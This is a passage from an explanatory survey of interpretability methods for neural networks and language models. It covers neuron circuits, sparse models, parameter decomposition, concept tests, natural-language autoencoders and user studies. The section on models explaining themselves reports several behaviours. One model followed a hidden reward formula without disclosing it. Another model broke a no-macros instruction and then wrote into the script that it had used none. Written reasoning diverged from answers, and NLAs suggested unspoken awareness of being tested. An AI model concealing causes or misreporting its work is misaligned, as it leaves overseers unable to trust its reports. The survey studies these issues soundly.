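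The result is strong evidence that neurons can give equally short circuits on this task, but short circuits aren't necessarily readable. To check whether people could understand the neurons, Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model, were particularly meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", similar to the groups of learned features that Anthropic's researchers had found in another model.

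For five of the six groups of neurons, rescaling the group's activations changed the model's top answer in the direction that the group's label suggested. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. These experiments used the original network, so the results don't depend on how faithfully a replacement model imitates it. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by how meaningful they looked, and the remaining 234 also contributed. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

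Ameisen and colleagues accept that tracing circuits with plain neurons can be informative, but they think cross-layer transcoders make circuits clear enough to justify their drawbacks. Arora and colleagues reply that nobody had made the relevant comparison, because Anthropic's test of neurons switched off the weakly active ones instead of selecting neurons with the same tracing method. They recommend trying neurons first, which seems right as a starting point because neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Learned features do leave some error, so they have to be clearly easier to read to make up for it.

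In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons are already readable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported that in 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reported that a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, put the figure near 90%. That audit counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as "neuron poles".

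Cammarata's best example is a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He argues that it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, because it also responds to foxes' faces, pool tables and V-shaped flames but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In his view, a neuron can acquire related meanings one after another. One neuron in a language model responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw it respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

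With a sample of 500, random error can move the 70% by only about four percentage points, so the definition of "one main meaning" matters far more. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds that definition too loose and thinks several examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. The commentary *I Can See Everything* points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Part of the increase must come from better tools and a different standard, since the estimate rose to 70% even for GPT-2 XL, which hasn't changed since 2023. The audit is a good reason to look at neurons again, but it doesn't yet show that explanations built from them are complete.

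### Training a network with fewer connections

For tabular data, Rudin advised building a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. When each neuron has few connections, a concept can't easily spread across many neurons.

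They then looked for the smallest circuit that performed each of 20 simple tasks to a set standard. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. For example, the circuit for ending a string with the same kind of quotation mark that began it has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

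Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. After 20 tokens, the average has fallen to 0.1, so the model closes only one. The researchers found that the model does fail this way on long lists, as do dense models of similar ability. Predicting a surprising error on new inputs is a harder test of an explanation than reproducing known outputs.

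Individual weights in weight-sparse transformers may also be interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights each had a meaning that could be explained on its own, which was not true of the dense models it tested for comparison.

These sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to produce a frontier model. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test. Like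 a transcoder, a bridged sparse model is a replacement model and needs the same checks.

### Splitting the parameters into parts

One can also leave the network as it is and divide its parameters into more readable pieces. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the reasoning: training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, so it is natural to look for them there. As a small example, take the matrix

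$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 1.5\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input (1, 1), the whole matrix gives (3, 3). The first part also gives (3, 3) and the second gives zero, so the first part is enough to explain the output. For the input (1, −1), the first part gives zero and the second gives the full output. The two parts add up to the original weights, so together they describe the matrix completely.

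*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method for finding such parts in a trained network, but each part was as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the storage needed by using parts like the two above, each of which is the product of a column and a row. A 768 by 3,072 weight matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but storing a part of this kind takes only 3,840 numbers.

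Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. A second network estimates how important each part is for each token. Training aims to make as few parts as possible important for each token, while ensuring that any combination of the others can be removed without changing the output. Testing only the removal of all the others together could miss parts that the network uses. For example, if one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged.

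The method found about 10,000 active parts, of which 205 were important for an average token. The table gives the model's error in predicting text when the researchers kept different selections of parts. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had needed to reach the same error.

| Parts kept | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
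| All parts, without a small unexplained remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.71 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of 6.7% (as a geometric mean), and a loss of 3.02 means 4.9%. The short explanations therefore leave out a noticeable part of what the model has learned. They do worse when someone searches for the combination of "unimportant" parts that does the most damage. After 20 steps of searching, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. A divergence of 25 means that the supposedly unimportant parts can wreck the output, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable.

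With each method trained in its usual way, the parts lost less accuracy than transcoders of the same sparsity. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained all the methods on the same objective, although the transcoders then did badly on objectives other than the one they were trained for. The parts were less prone to splitting. When the researchers allowed up to eight times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features grew with the space available. This is a good sign that the count reflects the network rather than a setting the researchers chose.

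The parts also explained some attention behaviour that transcoders leave out. One pair of parts made several attention heads attend to the preceding words, and removing the pair's contribution stopped all of them from doing so. These parts are new terms, so an explanation that uses them isn't purely in the original domain. But they are pieces of the network's own weights, and a person can edit the model by changing them. So far, the evidence comes from small models.

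### Concepts that people choose

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and others introduced in 2018, tests whether a network uses a particular concept. A doctor could use it to check whether a network relies on "irregular border" to recognise melanoma, without needing a list of everything in the network. To test whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", a person collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's activations for the two sets in one layer. The direction $v$ from the random pictures' activations towards those of the striped pictures stands for "stripes".

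TCAV then takes photographs of zebras and calculates, for each one, how the zebra score $h$ would change if the activations $a$ moved slightly in that direction:

$$S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v.$$

If the gradient is (2, −1) and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), then $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so more "stripes" would raise the score. Unlike LIME's weights, which describe one photograph, the TCAV score describes a whole class. It is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive.

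The classifier will find some direction for any set of pictures, even a random one. TCAV therefore repeats the procedure with many random sets and accepts a concept only if its scores differ consistently from chance. This doesn't help if the examples are biased. Suppose that activations of (1, 0) represent stripes and (0, 1) grass, and that all the striped examples were photographed on grass. The classifier may then learn the direction (0.71, 0.71). If the network uses only grass, with a gradient of (0, 1), $S$ is 0.71 for every photograph, so TCAV gives "stripes" a perfect score even though the network doesn't use stripes.

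Counting only the signs can mislead as well. If $S$ is +0.01 for 80 photographs and −1 for the other 20, the TCAV score is 0.8, but on average more of the concept would lower the output. A positive $S$ means that slightly more of the concept would raise the output, which doesn't show that the network relied on the stripes in a given photograph.

TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of. ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which Amirata Ghorbani and others published in 2019, finds candidate concepts automatically. It divides many photographs of one class into super-pixels at several scales, enlarges each piece to full image size and runs it through the network. It then groups pieces with similar activations, discards pieces that don't fit their group well, and gives each group a TCAV score.

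LIME gave segment 3 of the dog photograph a weight of 0.4, which shows where the evidence is. ACE would also help identify what the evidence is, by showing segment 3 next to pieces of other photographs that the network represents similarly. If those pieces are all pointed ears, the ears probably matter, and if they are all patches of grey fur in various shapes, the texture is more likely to matter.

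A person still has to decide what the pieces in a group have in common, and may see ears when the network is responding to a V-shaped outline. The groups also depend on which layer is used and how many groups are chosen. An enlarged ear on a plain background is an unusual picture, so its activations may differ from those of an ear on a dog, much as LIME's grey patches changed the network's input. A property without an outline, such as a sepia tone, appears in every piece, so it can't form a clear group of its own.

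Like TCAV, ACE has trouble separating things that occur together. For basketball photographs, Ghorbani and others found that the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. The network may really use jerseys as a shortcut, or the jersey pieces may share a direction with skin, arms or the court. One could test this by covering only the jerseys in new photographs, with more than one fill, and checking whether the network's probability for "basketball" falls.

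## When does a natural-language description explain a model?

ACE groups pieces of photographs, but a person still has to describe what the pieces have in common. Language models can now write such descriptions, but a false description can be as well written as a true one. A description explains a model only if it would have been different had the model computed its output differently.

A natural-language description can come from four sources. A program can put into words the attributions that another method has calculated. A separate model can learn to write justifications. A language model can answer questions about its own output. Another model can describe a network's neurons, learned features or activations.

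### Putting attributions into words

Rewording has the most direct link to the calculation, because the numbers are calculated before the sentence is written. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) does this for SHAP values. It selects the features with the largest contributions and lists each one's name, value and contribution, for example a living area of 2,090 square feet that adds $16,382 to a predicted house price. It then sends the list to the language model GPT-4o, with a note on what the model predicts, and asks for readable text. Putting the numbers into a template of fixed sentences would produce stiffer text, but it would avoid the risk of GPT-4o adding claims that aren't in the list.

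In the three-part photograph from the section on LIME, the surrogate's weights were 0.75 for the dog and 0.04 for the snow when the dog's head and body formed one super-pixel. A sound description would be "In this photograph, showing the dog instead of the fill raised the probability of 'dog' by 0.75, and showing the snow raised it by 0.04." Anyone with access to the network can check this by covering the two regions.

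The weights don't support the more natural sentence "The network recognised the dog by its head and ignored the snow." The weight of 0.75 is for the whole dog, so it can't show whether the head mattered. "Ignored" implies that the snow had a weight of zero, but its weight was 0.04, and even that may be too low if the fill was the snow's mean colour. The sentence also sounds like a general fact about the network, although the weights hold for only one photograph. A language model could easily write it, because people usually describe dogs this way.

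One can test a reworded explanation by comparing it with the attributions. Zytek and colleagues gave this job to GPT-4o as well. It grades accuracy $A$ as 1 if all the values and directions in the text are right and 0 otherwise. Completeness $C$ runs from 0 to 2, and fluency $F$ and conciseness $S$ from 0 to 4. The total is

$$G = 4A + 2C + F + S,$$

so each property contributes at most 4 points. On 50 test cases, the accuracy grades agreed with human grades 96% of the time. The table shows the weighted scores for three versions of the prompt.

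| Sample texts in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.3 |
| One written by a person | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.2 |
| One written by a person, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.0 |

The texts with the best total score were less accurate than the plain ones, but their better style outweighed their errors. Readers who care about faithfulness should therefore look at accuracy separately. An accuracy score of 3.80 means 95% of the texts were correct, but the scores Zytek and colleagues list for their nine datasets average only about 80% in their two best settings, so the 95% may leave out some datasets.

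Accuracy was zero on one set of texts about malware in PDF files. Zytek and colleagues suspect the cause was words such as "larger", which GPT-4o had picked up from the sample texts. The attributions list a file's size but not the sizes of other files, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the file is large. One sample calls a total size of 7 KB large. Another, about school results, uses the prediction for one student to claim that male students tend to fail more often. The grader also made mistakes, such as marking a correct sentence about a mushroom as wrong, possibly because the sentence linked a lack of odour to poison.

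Even a perfect grade shows only that the text matches the attributions, so if SHAP gives a feature the wrong attribution, an accurate text repeats the error. Readers may not notice such errors, since over 90% of the people surveyed in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) found texts made from SHAP values convincing.

### Training a model to write justifications

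An older approach skips the attributions. Hendricks and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a sentence generator that receives a photograph and the class that a classifier has predicted for it. Part of the training makes its sentences resemble reference sentences. Another part rewards sentences that are specific to the class. According to *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017), this reward models

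$$p(c \mid s),$$

the probability of the class $c$ given only the sentence $s$. Suppose "a bird with a red bill and a black cap" identifies a species with a probability of 0.9, and "a bird near water" identifies it with 0.1. The generator learns to prefer the first sentence. But the classifier may have relied on the water, and the sentence about the bill would still earn 0.9.

The sentence therefore depends on the classifier mainly through the predicted label. Hendricks and colleagues found that the class-specific reward also improved standard measures of sentence quality, even when the generator no longer received the class as an input. Those measures compare generated sentences with reference sentences, so they can't show whether a sentence reflects the classifier's calculation.

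*Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) addresses a different fault. A generator may mention a red bill because the species usually has one, even if the bill is out of view. The paper's "phrase-critic" matches each noun phrase with a region of the photograph and picks the candidate sentence whose phrases fit best. This catches mentions of a bill that isn't visible, but not mentions of a visible bill that the classifier never used. To check whether the classifier used the bill, one would have to cover it and run the classifier again.

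### Asking the model itself

A language model can also give reasons for its own answers. The same weights produce the answer and the reason, but this doesn't guarantee that the reason reflects how the model produced the answer. The reason is a second output, and the model can base it on the reasons people usually give, which it learned from human text.

One can test a stated reason by editing the input. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability of answer $y$ for input $x$, and let $x_{-r}$ be the same input without the thing that the reason names. The effect of removing it is

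$$\Delta_r = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{-r}).$$

If $\Delta_r$ is near zero, the answer probably didn't depend on the stated reason, unless something else in the input can take its place. If removing something that isn't in the explanation changes the answer, the explanation has left out a cause.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such an omission. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers removed the formula, the model always gave an odd number, which identifies the formula as a cause. However, the effect depended on small details of the prompt and didn't appear when they used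 the model's public interface.

A model's account can also be false about something easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how another model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told not to use macros in a script, used one anyway, and added a line to the script stating that it had used none.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model reads this text while producing the answer, so the text can affect the answer and may explain it. It needs the same tests as any other stated reason. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, cite studies from 2023 and 2025 for the view that it isn't always reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a failure in which Opus 4.6's written calculations kept arriving at 24 while the model kept answering 48, so something other than the written steps must have influenced the output.

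How much of its internal state can a model put into words at all? In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They measured how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ in layer $\ell$ at word $t$ affects the final layer at that word and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

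$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The model's own matrix $W_U$ converts final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lens therefore lists the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. After they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

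The lens is designed to find directions that affect words, so Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link to the model's reports was expected. In a more informative second experiment, they split the activation pattern for each concept into a part made of up to 16 of these word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping that part for another concept's moved the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5% of trials. This fell to zero when the researchers also stopped the remainder from affecting the word directions in other layers.

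A model's report of a concept can have a causal link to its internal state, but only to a small part of that state, and the rest can still affect what the model does. In one test, a passage required an adjective as its next word, and the model supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question asked for the part of speech. A model asked to explain such a choice afterwards may therefore have to work out a reason that it didn't represent in words at the time. The experiments also concern naming a concept, which is easier than naming the cause of a decision.

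### Scoring descriptions of neurons and features

The labels on neurons and on the features of sparse autoencoders usually come from a different model. The procedure starts by collecting texts that activate a neuron strongly. A language model reads them and writes a description, such as "names of people". To score the description, another model reads it together with new text and predicts the neuron's activation on each word. The score can be the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the predictions $s_i$:

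$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}.$$

Suppose the neuron actually responds to capital letters. On "Anna met Tom today", its activations are 8, 0, 6 and 0. The predictions based on the description "names of people" are 10, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.98 even though the description is wrong, because the only capitalized words in the sentence are names. On "Anna met Tom on Monday in London", the neuron also responds to "Monday" and "London", with activations of 7 and 8. The predictions for both words are zero, and the correlation falls to 0.50.

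In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) trace the automated procedure to a 2023 study of GPT-2's neurons by Bills and others at OpenAI. They note that Bills and others had already pointed out that the score can't distinguish a correct description from one that is merely correlated with it.

The score also tests only when a neuron is active, not how it affects the model's output. Two neurons could have identical activations on every text, while one raises the model's output score for "London" and the other lowers it. They would get the same description and the same correlation. To find out what a neuron does, researchers have to change its activation and observe the output, as Arora and colleagues did with their "Texas" neurons.

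### Reading activations out as text

Researchers have also trained models to describe a whole activation vector instead of one neuron at a time. In 2024, Pan and others trained models to answer questions about a language model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples. A researcher might insert an activation into one of these models and ask which language the text is in.

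The question can suggest an answer, and activation oracles sometimes invent one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness as problems and adds that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. The answer could then be right without reflecting anything the original model had concluded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by about 10% in either direction.

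Their main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs no question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a text $z$ of four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor receives only this text and returns an activation $\hat h$.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to a small error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

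They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The text is readable because training starts from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would represent at a given point in a passage, and because a penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to that starting point.

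Two researchers could therefore get different texts from the same activations by starting from different guesses. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One NLA started from Claude's best guesses and another from guesses Claude had deliberately made false. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the NLAs' claims were true of the text Qwen was reading.

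| Starting guesses | FVE at the start | FVE after training | True claims at the start | True claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

An NLA whose claims were 99.3% false reconstructed the activations almost as well as the normal one. Training improved the normal NLA's reconstructions but made its claims less accurate. Part of the reason may be that even the false texts usually quoted the last word correctly. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, the one about the last word, still reached an FVE of 0.67.

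Training does affect the descriptions' content, however. In another run, every starting guess ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. That sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it used up space without helping the reconstructor. Larger models also do better. According to the same article, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were true, but only 24% of its claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring words.

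Šekrst and Geld conclude from the training objective that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation without describing what the activation does, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. The false but successful NLA is a clear example. The argument doesn't prove that a given text is wrong, but a high FVE can't show that it is right. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs carry over to lightly fine-tuned versions of a model with little loss of FVE, but this doesn't show that the texts are right for those versions either. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) suggests that, as with sparse autoencoders, reproducing a model's activations closely may not be enough to reproduce its behaviour.

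Editing the text gives stronger evidence. Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot with a line that ends in "rabbit". The NLA's text mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote that line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time after this change.

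The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment, in the test with the odd numbers, avoids this problem because its edit replaced no number words. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, and the model gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the text captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit would have the same effect if the text captured a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. Their weaker reading seems safer, because the edit shows that the text reflects something that affects the output, but not that this is a belief.

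The same dispute affects claims that a model recognizes it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, NLA texts indicated such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model had written nothing about it. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. This would happen if the model represented being under evaluation, but also if it represented only how artificial a prompt looked.

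NLAs have been most convincing as a source of leads. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the NLA texts described the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples were independent evidence, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether each NLA text was true.

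### Do the texts help predict what a model will do?

Bazzani and Mossing built tests in which they knew the right answer. In one, the small model Qwen3-8B guessed facts about an essay's writer, such as their native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it guessed better from NLA texts made from its own activations than from the essay. This suggests that activations can contain information that a model doesn't use when asked directly.

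Another test checks whether the NLA's text reveals the cause of an answer. The researchers showed Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square next to one option in each. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and ran Qwen again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced it. A second language model then read the NLA's text for the activation at the square and judged whether Qwen had followed the hint. The researchers compared this judgement with the result of removing the square.

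They also tried to make the texts more truthful by rewarding claims that a language model could verify and penalising false ones. After 50 extra training steps with this reward, the texts contained noticeably fewer false claims about the input. When they applied the reward throughout training, the texts became vague, which also lowers the risk of false claims. But neither this reward nor the other improvements made the NLAs better at detecting the influence of the hint. A text can therefore describe a model's input more accurately without better explaining why the model gave its answer.

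A more general test asks whether an explanation improves someone's predictions:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a language model reads a conversation and estimates whether an edit to the input would change another model's behaviour. In some runs it can also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder, up to five times. Bazzani and Mossing report that Karvonen and others found no improvement from using several such tools, including NLAs, compared with reading the conversation alone.

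Activations may contain little information about what the model would do with a different input, or the conversation may already contain most of what a predictor can use. In either case, someone who can rerun the model should edit the input and look at the result instead of relying on the description. The description is still useful for deciding which edit to try, especially when the conversation offers no clue, as with the English messages that received Russian answers.

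## Which form do people understand and use better?

Researchers who test explanations on people have measured four outcomes: preference (which explanation people like better), simulation (how well they can predict the model's output), error detection (whether they notice when the model is wrong), and joint decision quality (how often a person working with the model reaches the right answer). A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, a buyer might like a chart of price contributions and predict the model's price from it, yet still accept an absurd price. The Pyreal studies measured preference, while the husky-and-wolf study came closer to measuring error detection.

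### The cost of new concepts

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) calls the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". These can be raw features, derived features such as "chair" for a collection of pixels, or typical examples. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, use the term only for new concepts that an explanation defines, and measured the burden these concepts place on the reader.

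Participants were given if-then rules about the food and medicine of imaginary aliens, so that they couldn't rely on outside knowledge. They predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether changing one observation would change the answer. The rules contained one, three or five concepts, either spelled out inside the rules or defined separately under a name. For example, the rule "if calm and weekend and sunny, then grains" spells out the concept "calm and weekend". The other version first defines "relaxed" as "calm and weekend", then uses the rule "if relaxed and sunny, then grains".

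Each extra concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while an extra line of rules added only about 1 second. Separate definitions made people 8 seconds slower in the food version and 13 seconds slower in the medicine version. These definitions added three lines on average, which would account for only about 3 of those seconds. People also rated explanations with more concepts as harder to use. Their accuracy didn't change significantly, perhaps because the researchers had told them to put accuracy before speed.

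The analysis of these two experiments included 117 of the 300 people recruited. Most of the others were excluded because they had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already do the task. They also apply to concepts that a reader has to learn from the explanation, such as an unfamiliar feature from a sparse autoencoder. A doctor, by contrast, already knows what "irregular border" means, so the term may save her time.

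### Seeing two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used only original-domain features and varied how much of a linear regression people could see. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded price for all but one apartment.

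In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, being better at predicting a model's output didn't lead to better decisions made with its help. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at predicting its output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people shown the eight-feature model as a black box followed that model's. Following the model more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments its prices were more accurate than the participants' final estimates.

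Seeing the model's coefficients even made people worse at detecting its errors. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price. People who could see this coefficient corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result. In both experiments, people without a model priced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms more accurately than people with a model.

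Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. An unplanned analysis supports this, since the eight-feature model with visible coefficients, which put the most information on the screen, had the worst results for simulation and for pricing ordinary apartments. The participants were lay people using one simple model, so experts might do better. The coefficients did help the researchers, who used them to work out which apartments the model would overprice. A readable model may therefore be more useful to someone auditing it in advance than to someone judging one case.

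### Examples, regions and highlighted words

In the 2020 study *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues asked lay people which of two explanations was better. After removing careless responses, they had 4,970 answers from 455 people. The table shows how often people chose a method when it was one of the two options, so a method of average popularity scores about 50%.

| Method | Photographs | Short texts | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
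|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ (coarse regions) | 50.8% | not tested | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| LIME (super-pixels or words) | 47.7% | 70.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | not tested | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Anchor (if-then rules) | 38.9% | 25.8% | not tested | not tested |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |

The examples were the training cases whose late-layer activations were most similar to the new case's. Whole training examples belong to the original domain in Sokol and Flach's terms, so people preferred original-domain explanations for everything except text. For text, the nearest examples often seemed unrelated to the new message, while LIME's highlighted words were easy to read. LIME's super-pixels did somewhat better than saliency maps but far worse than examples. Jeyakumar and colleagues had to tune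 the segmentation by hand.

Pictures of similar ships can reassure someone that "ship" is the right label without showing which part of the photograph the network used. Jeyakumar and colleagues also mention that an explanation of the label "airplane" may highlight the sky when people expect it to highlight the plane. People may like this explanation less even if the network relies on the sky. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 study by Hase and others in which people's preferences among explanations didn't correlate with how well they could predict the model's behavior.

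### Clinicians with text, saliency maps or both

Kayser and colleagues measured preference and the quality of joint decisions in the same study. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was present. The suggestions came with no explanation, a saliency map, a text explanation, or both a map and text, with 20 X-rays in each condition. Participants believed they were using four different systems, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of its suggestions were right.

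| Explanation | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first by | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 42.8 |
| Text and saliency map | 2.05 | 40.0% | 43.1 |
| None | 2.98 | 14.4% | 36.0 |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 39.6 |

The clinicians liked text and thought the system with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. Over all cases, however, their own accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. (Saliency masks did help the radiologists in the study by Senoner and others, but those participants were specialists.)

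The differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues looked only at wrong suggestions. Clinicians who had only the text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate on these than those who had both forms, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who had only the map. The text-only group was relying too much on the system. An overall average can hide this effect. If 30% of the suggestions are wrong, a loss of 7.3 points on them lowers the average by 2.2 points, and a gain of 3.1 points on the correct suggestions would cancel it out.

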